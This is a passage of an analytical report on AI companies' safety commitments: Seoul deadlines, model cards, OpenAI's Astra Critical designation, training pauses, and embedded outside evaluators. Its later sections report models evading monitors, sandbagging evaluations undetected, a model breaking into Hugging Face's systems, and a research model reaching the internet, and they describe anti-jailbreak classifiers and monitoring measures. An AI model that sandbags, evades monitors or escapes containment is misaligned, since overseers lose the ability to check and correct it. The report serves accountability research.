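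The survey produces facts that an audit of public documents would miss. OpenAI, for example, told the institute it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. But the institute can't verify the answers, and says it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

### Which companies met the Seoul deadline

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. This promise is one of the easiest to check because it has a date and requires a public document. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a web page that tracks the frameworks, listed twelve published policies in March 2025. Ten came from the original signatories and two from Nvidia and Magic, which had joined the commitments only on 7 February (MLex, 2025).

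| Position at the deadline | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published in 2023 or 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver |
| Framework published in February 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Draft published in February 2025 | xAI |
| No framework on METR's list | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai (then called Zhipu) |

Nine of the sixteen companies had published a finished framework, or ten if xAI's draft counts. Five of the nine did so within about a week of the summit, which suggests the deadline affected at least when they published.

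The Midas Project (2025) applied a stricter test, checking the content of each framework against the commitments. It concluded that most of the sixteen companies had not met every part of their promise. It criticized Meta and xAI, which had published documents, as well as Mistral, which hadn't. The two counts differ because METR's list records only whether a document exists, whereas judging whether a document explains its thresholds well enough takes interpretation.

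The commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline. In June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai had still not published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not published one either, but they had never signed the commitments.

Companies also have to implement the frameworks they publish. The institute recorded Anthropic and Meta as having implemented most of their frameworks by mid-2026, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind as still implementing theirs.

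### xAI's missing framework

xAI's draft of February 2025 ran to eight pages and applied only to future models that the company wasn't yet developing. xAI wrote that it planned to release an updated version within three months, which meant by 10 May. That day passed without a new version. The Midas Project noticed, and TechCrunch, a technology news site, reported on 13 May that xAI had not acknowledged the missed date on its official channels.

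xAI published the finished framework on 20 August, 102 days late. In the meantime, on 9 July, it had released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, so for six weeks the public was using that model under a policy that existed only as a draft.

xAI's lapse was visible because it had dated its draft framework and promised to finish it within three months. If it had promised to finish "in due course", nobody could have said that it was late. IBM and Samsung had no framework on METR's list, but they had not set a second deadline that reporters could check.

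### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and opened it to users of its free app within days. It published no model card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards. Google had promised in the White House commitments to publish such a report for every significant new public release, but the commitment set no deadline.

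Google told TechCrunch in early April that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model's safety, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release and before the model became generally available in June. Specialists complained to reporters that the six-page card contained little about the results of the safety tests.

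Whether Google broke its promise depends on the meaning of "public release". On Google's reading, it published the model card two months early. On the ordinary reading, millions of people could use the model for three weeks before Google published any safety report on it. The text of the promise allows both readings, but the ordinary one fits its purpose better, because a report can't inform people's decision to use a model that they already use.

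The gap was easy to see because the release was public and people expected a report with it. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of violating its Seoul commitments, and the company replied that it was fulfilling them.

### OpenAI's 20% for alignment research

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. It promised the team, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, which dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

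A few days later, Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to providing 20%. It cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already told Leike that he was right and that the company had "a lot more to do".

This promise was hard to apply even though it contained a number, because OpenAI had never told the team how it would spread the 20% over the four years, according to Fortune's sources. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, so that it owed the team 20. If it spread them evenly, the team would have received 5 units a year, or a little over 4 by the time it broke up in May 2024. If OpenAI planned to deliver most of the 20 units in the fourth year, it could have given the team almost nothing by then without breaking the promise.

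In August 2024 Altman restated the promise as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". The new version may cover far more computing power, since it isn't limited to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. But it also covers many more activities. Filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT could count as a safety effort, even though it would do nothing for the research OpenAI had announced.

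The four-year period runs until July 2027, but the team that was supposed to receive the computing power no longer exists. Outsiders know about the shortfall only because people who left the company talked about it. OpenAI has published no figures that would confirm or refute their account.

### Anthropic's reports on itself

Along with the evaluations that finished three days late and the missing elicitation techniques, Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had changed its test of whether a model could act on its own. The first version of its policy had listed placeholder tasks for this test. Anthropic replaced them in its latest evaluations without revising the policy, although the policy arguably required a revision. It said that the new tasks were a better test, that none of the lapses had posed more than minimal risk, and that it would clear up such ambiguities earlier in future.

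Outsiders could not have found any of these lapses on their own, because they didn't know when the three-month period had started or which techniques the testers had used. Anthropic's admissions are therefore a good sign that it is willing to report small failures. They are poor evidence about whether it would report a large one, because admitting a three-day delay does a company very little harm.

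### Promises that companies kept

Most of the promises that outsiders can confirm were kept involve publishing a document or joining a group. All sixteen companies in Wang and colleagues' study reported what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. All but Apple listed uses they considered inappropriate. Nine of the original Seoul signatories published finished frameworks on time.

Companies have also kept some promises that involve more work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined an agreement, run by the Frontier Model Forum, to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats and dangerous capabilities. This is close to what they had promised the White House. The forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but according to the Future of Life Institute it did not say who had shared what. Outsiders can therefore confirm that the agreement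 exists, but not that companies have shared information under it.

The record fits the prediction that companies keep promises that require little of them more reliably than demanding ones. This evidence is weak, though, because outsiders can seldom tell whether a company kept a demanding promise about its internal work.

### Which lapses come to light

Each of the four company cases came to light in a different way. xAI missed a deadline it had published. Google released a product without the expected document. Former employees talked about OpenAI, and Anthropic reported itself. An outsider with only public information can discover lapses only in the first two ways, and both of those cases involved a late document.

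Known cases of broken promises can mislead, because outsiders see some failures more easily than others. Suppose that an AI company called Larkfield makes twenty promises to publish something by a certain date and breaks two of them. It also makes twenty promises about internal work, such as security and research budgets, and breaks ten. If outsiders notice every late document but learn of only one in ten internal failures, they will know of two broken publication promises and one broken internal promise, even though Larkfield broke five times as many internal promises.

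lapses found = (2 × 100%) + (10 × 10%) = 3

Larkfield broke its internal promises five times as often as its public ones. A reader of the news would miss this and conclude that its main problem is late documents, which account for two of the three known lapses.

The same effect distorts comparisons between companies. If Brightwater makes only vague promises about internal work, it may have no known lapses. A company with many critics, former employees and reporters watching it will also seem to break more promises than an equally careless company that few people follow.

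Counting known lapses therefore can't show how often AI companies break their promises. Wang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by scoring every signatory on the same fixed list of commitments, which also counts kept promises and vague ones. Their scores still depend on what each company chose to publish. None of these audits tested a promise to hold back a finished model, which is the kind that costs a company most.

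## What companies did when a model reached a threshold

In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would give serious help to an amateur trying to make a biological weapon. It had written down in advance what it would do in that case, had safeguards ready, and released the model with them. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, could break into well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI had promised in advance that it would then halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards, and outsiders still can't tell whether that promise ever took effect.

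### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the relevant threshold as the ability to "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that could do this needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which have one standard for preventing misuse and another for preventing theft of the model's weights.

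The rule also covered doubtful cases. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the company had to apply the higher level if it had "not yet determined" that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is ten networks, and Larkfield's model breaks into eight in one trial and twelve in the next. Under a rule like Anthropic's, Larkfield would need the safeguards until it could show that the model was well below ten. If the rule covered only models known to have crossed the threshold, Larkfield could release this one without them while its testers argued about the result.

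Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard while it was still studying whether the model needed it. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of the tests that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed differently from any model they had tried. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to prepare the ASL-3 protections for its next most advanced model, partly to practise running them. It reserved the right to remove them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

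As Anthropic described its policy, it required the safeguards for any model that the company couldn't confirm was far enough below the threshold. But Anthropic called using them a precaution and said that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution", which makes them sound optional.

To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate language models that read requests and answers as they appear and block a narrow range of material. At first, they blocked only material about biological weapons. They mainly target "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's defences through a long series of questions. Anthropic didn't design them to block single facts anyone can look up, such as the formula for sarin. It also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, monitored conversations after the fact, and let vetted users apply for exemptions. Testers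 had already found a few jailbreaks that might work, and Anthropic said it had identified fixes for them.

To prevent theft, Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls. An employee who wanted access to model weights now needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights took up 1,000 gigabytes and only 10 gigabytes an hour could leave, a thief would need 100 hours to copy them, and the security staff would have four days to notice. (These numbers are invented, and Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary.)

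Anthropic had expected ASL-3 to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security, and it reported 5.2%, counting "security-adjacent roles". At a company of 1,000 people, that would be 52 employees, and excluding three in adjacent roles would bring the share below 5%.

The main requirements had no numbers. Anthropic's safeguards had to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, but Anthropic had deliberately not specified in the standard how long testers should try or what result would count as a failure. Anthropic judged that it had met the standard. Outsiders could test part of that judgement by trying to get past the classifiers, but they could not inspect how the weights were protected.

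### The security standard that changed eight days earlier

Anthropic stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders on 14 May, eight days before it released Opus 4. The policy defined these insiders more broadly than the term suggests, as anyone who had lasting access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. This included an ordinary engineer who might ask to use those systems for an afternoon.

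The second person's approval partly closes this gap by making theft by an engineer harder, and Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against such insiders. But it loosened the standard just before it had to meet it. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have had to make the case that those defences were good enough before it released the model, and nobody outside the company knows whether it could have done so.

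The journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that Anthropic had said Opus 4 did not need fourth-level (ASL-4) protections, although it had not published the detailed warning tests it had once promised for that level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one did contain thresholds for ASL-4. It also denied that it could change its commitments at any time, saying that changes had to go through a defined process. That process did not stop Anthropic from changing a standard in the week before it applied.

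### What OpenAI had promised to do at Critical

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

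OpenAI wrote that it would "halt further development" of a model at this level until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". This instruction is one of the firmest in any safety framework, with no "may" or "as appropriate". A separate provision requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

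The instruction to halt is weak because it requires only that safeguards be "specified". Suppose that Larkfield promises to stop work on any model that breaks into thirty networks until it has specified fourth-level safeguards. If a model breaks into thirty-one on Monday, Larkfield's managers could end the duty to halt on Tuesday by writing a two-page description of the safeguards they would want, even though nobody has built any of them. Larkfield would still need some protection during development, but its managers would decide how much was sufficient.

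When OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, it included an appendix with security practices and example safeguards for the High level but none for the Critical level. AI Lab Watch noted at the time that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it did not promise to do so. In May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a separate document about its legal duties, it still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

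### From the August warning to the September release

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its model Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to all uses in which the model acts on its own through software tools.

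In July, another of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave both Astra and this break-in as reasons for slowing down. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also announced that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios reported that a rewrite was already under way.

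OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it designated Astra as Critical and published some of its evidence in *Path to Astra*. In one set of tests, Astra had to exploit 20 serious flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and it found and exploited two more that were previously unknown. In tests led by experts, it took control of a computer through a well-defended browser when the browser opened a file, and gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

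These results may not meet the threshold, which refers to "many" critical systems, because they come from browser software and one operating system. OpenAI could have used that word to delay the designation, and it deserves some credit for applying it anyway.

Astra went on sale on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got it first and that paying ChatGPT customers would follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers. It admitted that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

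| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Position under the April 2025 framework | What an outsider could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Warned that Astra might be Critical | Not mentioned; OpenAI had promised to publish results only for major deployments | The warning |
| 7 August | Tightened controls and paused Astra work that didn't meet them | Extra safeguards required for a model "forecasted to reach" Critical | Only that OpenAI said so |
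| Announced 18 August | Paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run | Permitted; required if Astra was already Critical and OpenAI had no Critical standard | Only that OpenAI said so, without exact dates for the pause |
| 18 August | Announced changes to the framework | Permitted, and expected before any model reached Critical | That no new version came out before the designation |
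| 28 August | Restarted the large run | Permitted if OpenAI had specified a Critical standard or Astra wasn't yet Critical | Only that OpenAI said so |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical | Required if the evidence met the threshold, which OpenAI judged | The designation and OpenAI's summary of its tests |
| 3 September | Released Astra with stronger safeguards and limited access | Permitted if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The release and the limits on access |

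### Whether OpenAI had to halt

The instruction to halt depended on when Astra reached the Critical level and when OpenAI specified a Critical standard. If Astra was Critical by 7 August and the standard didn't yet exist, OpenAI should have halted Astra's development. By its own account, it instead continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. If OpenAI finished the standard before it settled Astra's status on 1 September, the duty to halt may never have applied. Both versions are consistent with what OpenAI has published. OpenAI didn't mention the instruction in any of its three posts, on 7 August, 18 August and 1 September.

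For the 25 days between the warning and the designation, OpenAI treated Astra as a model that might be Critical. Anthropic's 2025 rule would have required the next level of safeguards given that much doubt. OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards when a model is only forecast to become Critical. But the halt doesn't apply to such models, so a company can delay it by continuing to test.

OpenAI restarted the large run only after putting "new safety and security requirements" in place. It explained that safeguards for a model like Astra must deal with both criminals using the model and the model itself attacking systems without authorisation. Outsiders can't tell from this explanation and the list of measures how good the measures have to be, though OpenAI can reply that it specified a standard by setting the new requirements.

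OpenAI reported that, in one test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that the model didn't refuse fell by almost four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%, and further filters and monitoring cover some of the remainder. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI didn't publish a pass mark, whereas Larkfield's was 95%. Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to choose an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. If it had published the threshold for this test beforehand, outsiders could have seen whether 91.5% was a pass.

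OpenAI itself disclosed a weakness in the monitoring. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, and it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI pointed out that most of these results came from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol overall.

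Under the framework, if a High or Critical model can undermine safeguards, OpenAI plans to require a case for the safeguards that holds up despite that ability. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, but outsiders cannot check from its overview how much that conclusion depends on monitors that Astra can sometimes evade.

### The pause that followed an incident

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again less than three weeks after releasing Astra. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it stopped training and evaluating them from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This pause was slightly shorter than the one in August but broader, since the August pause covered only reinforcement learning on models meant for release.

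No model had reached a new threshold. When OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, the framework requires it to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but doesn't mention a pause. One could argue that OpenAI had to stop because a Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development, and containment that lets a model reach the internet isn't sufficient. That argument depends on how serious the failure was, and only OpenAI had the facts to judge that.

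Outsiders learned about this pause more than a week after it began. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, says that OpenAI announced it on 29 September. The incident came only 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large run under the stricter requirements. OpenAI hasn't made clear whether the same systems were involved, but either those requirements had a gap or some of its research was still running without them.

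### The dispute over the preparedness team

During the August events, newspapers reported that OpenAI no longer had a team to apply the framework. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times story that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI moved this work to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biology and cybersecurity, and reportedly described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

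OpenAI denied it the next day, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story. A spokesperson told the site that had published Constantin's article, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

The two accounts mostly agree on who does the work but disagree on whether that arrangement is still a team. OpenAI didn't break its framework under either account, because the framework assigns duties to the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive and doesn't require a preparedness team. But if the Financial Times is right, OpenAI reorganised the people who measured dangerous capabilities about a week before it had to make its most important decision about such a capability. The reorganisation didn't prevent the Critical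 designation, but outsiders can't tell whether it affected the judgement that Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

### New guidelines without a new framework

During the September pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its guidelines for making safety cases for training runs. The company said developers should now have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

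According to 卜's news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, each case should cover the model's training, containment and monitoring. Someone else writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause every affected run if it discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw. It should also publish its findings after investigating a serious incident.

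The veto would be the biggest change, because the guidelines would let any one of several people stop a run. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive can go ahead whatever the advisers recommend. OpenAI said it was putting the guidelines into practice and expected them to change. But the framework is still in force, so it isn't clear who would prevail in a disagreement.

The September guidelines are also stricter about alarms. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that staff had to pause a run immediately if they couldn't dismiss an urgent alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI's own wording was looser and said that the teams "are expected to pause the activity". Under the September guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. An unanswered alert therefore no longer requires a person to decide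 to pause, although someone who acknowledges the alert could still let the run continue.

In November, OpenAI described its safeguards at each stage from research to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop works like an if-then commitment, with a clear trigger and a fixed response. OpenAI can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. An evaluator with access could time this, but the 35-second figure doesn't specify when someone must give the order.

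OpenAI does not appear to have replaced the Preparedness Framework by early December. In its September post, OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. Its *Safety* page lists no new version in announcements from 7 October to 9 November, and its November post describes safeguards but sets no new thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI has proposed thresholds for the whole industry but has left open where the first one should be and how a company would pass it.

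### Did the thresholds change what the companies did?

The best evidence that thresholds changed what companies did comes from cases where a company gave one model more protection than another. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4, but under the older, weaker standard because Sonnet 4 had improved less on the weapons tests. OpenAI already monitored training and evaluations that involved tools for all models at least as capable as Sol. On 7 August, once it thought that Astra might be Critical, it extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. This took substantial computing power, since OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much as the work it monitored.

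The thresholds explain less about when OpenAI stopped. It gave both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible status as reasons for slowing down in August, including the two-week pause, so the threshold may be only part of the reason. The September pause followed an incident, and no model had reached a new threshold. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The framework is supposed to give a warning before harm occurs, but in this case OpenAI tightened its rules after the harm had occurred.

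The timing of the rule changes could also suggest that the companies decided case by case. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before applying it, and OpenAI announced a rewrite of its rules eleven days after warning about Astra. OpenAI's rewrite is less suspicious than it looks, because the company had said in 2025 that it would need one before any model became Critical. But the rewrite came too late. OpenAI had almost sixteen months to write a Critical standard while no model needed it, and it had not published one when it designated Astra.

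It seems that the thresholds influenced which safeguards a model received, while managers kept control over whether to stop and for how long. The thresholds still achieved more than the ethics principles did. Anthropic built classifiers and security controls before it was sure it needed them, and its engineers could hardly have worked out from a promise to "avoid harm" which ones to build or when.

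Anthropic and OpenAI each judged their own safeguards sufficient and went ahead. Neither permanently withheld a finished model after announcing that its safeguards had failed. They may have been right, since a company that prepares well should rarely have to cancel a release. But each company set its own standard, ran most of the tests and decided the result, and OpenAI did this without publishing its standard. If it had published one before 28 August, outsiders could have compared the restart of its largest run with a rule written before OpenAI knew the result.

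## Outside inspection and legal enforcement

When OpenAI restarted its largest training run in August 2026, it said it had first introduced new safety requirements, but outsiders could not verify this. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that staff from other organisations would work inside their companies and publish what they found. A California law in force since January 2026 lets the state fine a large AI company for breaking its own safety framework. The outside evaluators cannot punish a company, and the state officials who can fine it do not automatically see the partial evidence available to the evaluators.

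### What the evaluators may see and publish

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Altman then promised the same for OpenAI. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that examines models' internal workings.

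| Evaluator | Scope | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Six staff, with internal tools like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic can't veto findings, but can require redactions in preset categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
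| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring is planned | Saved versions of the model and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models used only internally |
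| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Researchers who analyse models' internals on Goodfire's own platform | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire publishes some |

METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to having an employee's access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic provides the team with equipment and office space, and compares the arrangement to examiners working inside the banks they oversee. At OpenAI, each organisation has a narrower task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the nonprofit's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

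Conversations with staff are also restricted. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations really seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This requirement may well deter an employee from reporting a broken rule. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

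Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but concluded that it didn't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce's description of its access supports that conclusion. But OpenAI calls this a first phase and intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027, so it could still keep the pledge.

Apollo also can't publish something an employee said unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement. Suppose an employee mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records, it can report it, subject to redactions. If it can't find the gap and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that doesn't appear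 in its records.

### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its first assessment under closer access, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though it received free use of Anthropic's models. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part.

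Goodfire's position is more commercial. Mowshowitz wrote that its work looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down.

Refusing payment removes only one conflict of interest. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR.

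Careful disclosure can reduce the first problem, because readers can take the ties into account. The second is harder to fix, because Anthropic could end METR's access and face no penalty except bad publicity, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiner. METR would be free to tell the public that it had been shut out, and that threat may discourage a company that has made a point of inviting inspectors in from ending their access. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

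### What METR found and what Anthropic redacted

METR's first assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The assessors interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

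Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the preset categories it described in October. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

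METR had also reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report under older terms, which let the company veto publication altogether. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic redacted nothing. The review under better terms had more redactions, probably because the evaluators saw far more secrets, whereas the earlier review was based only on the internal version of the report. Counting redactions would make the earlier review look more open, although METR learned much less from it.

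After the deeper inspection, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but disagreed about its early-warning threshold, which the review said the models had plausibly already crossed.

The public report gave readers little reason to suspect this. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

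The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters under Anthropic's policy. The policy's definition of a "highly capable" model includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to highly capable models. In fairness, Anthropic's best estimate was below 2, and it gave METR the document that revealed its doubts.

The redactions apply to legislators as well as competitors. Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full METR assessment, and the company declined on 4 December. He wrote back the same day requesting a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that commercial secrets might justify withholding material from the public, but not from a committee that would keep it private (Byrne, 2026).

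### Promises that only an insider can check

Outside testers used to do most of their work on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that such tests miss harm a model may do inside the company long before its release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm, and testers cannot learn about these from the finished model.

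Outsiders would need internal records to check many of the commitments that AI companies have made, such as whether Anthropic waited 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one, whether OpenAI paused a training run after an unanswered alert, or whether either company protected its model weights as it had promised.

Suppose Larkfield promises to monitor every session in which its newest model works inside the company. An evaluator obtains two sets of records for September, one listing all 40,000 sessions and the other listing the 38,800 that the monitor checked. The evaluator can tell from these records, but couldn't have learned by testing the model, that the monitor covered 97% of the sessions and Larkfield broke its promise 1,200 times.

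But the evaluator needed the complete list of sessions. If Larkfield had offered the records of a single project with 5,000 sessions, all of them monitored, the evaluator would have found no gap. Likewise, an inspector with access to only one training run can't confirm a promise about every run. METR's current alignment assessment at OpenAI has this limit, because it covers only the largest run. METR's separate work on OpenAI's monitoring has already been useful. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system the company used to watch its internal AI agents.

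Access doesn't help inspectors when the promise they are checking is unclear. Cotra (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. An inspector who reads every document at Larkfield still can't establish whether it tested its models "regularly". Clear procedures can also be the wrong ones. In the chemical industry, compulsory certification by outside auditors had no discernible effect on emissions.

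### What California's SB 53 requires

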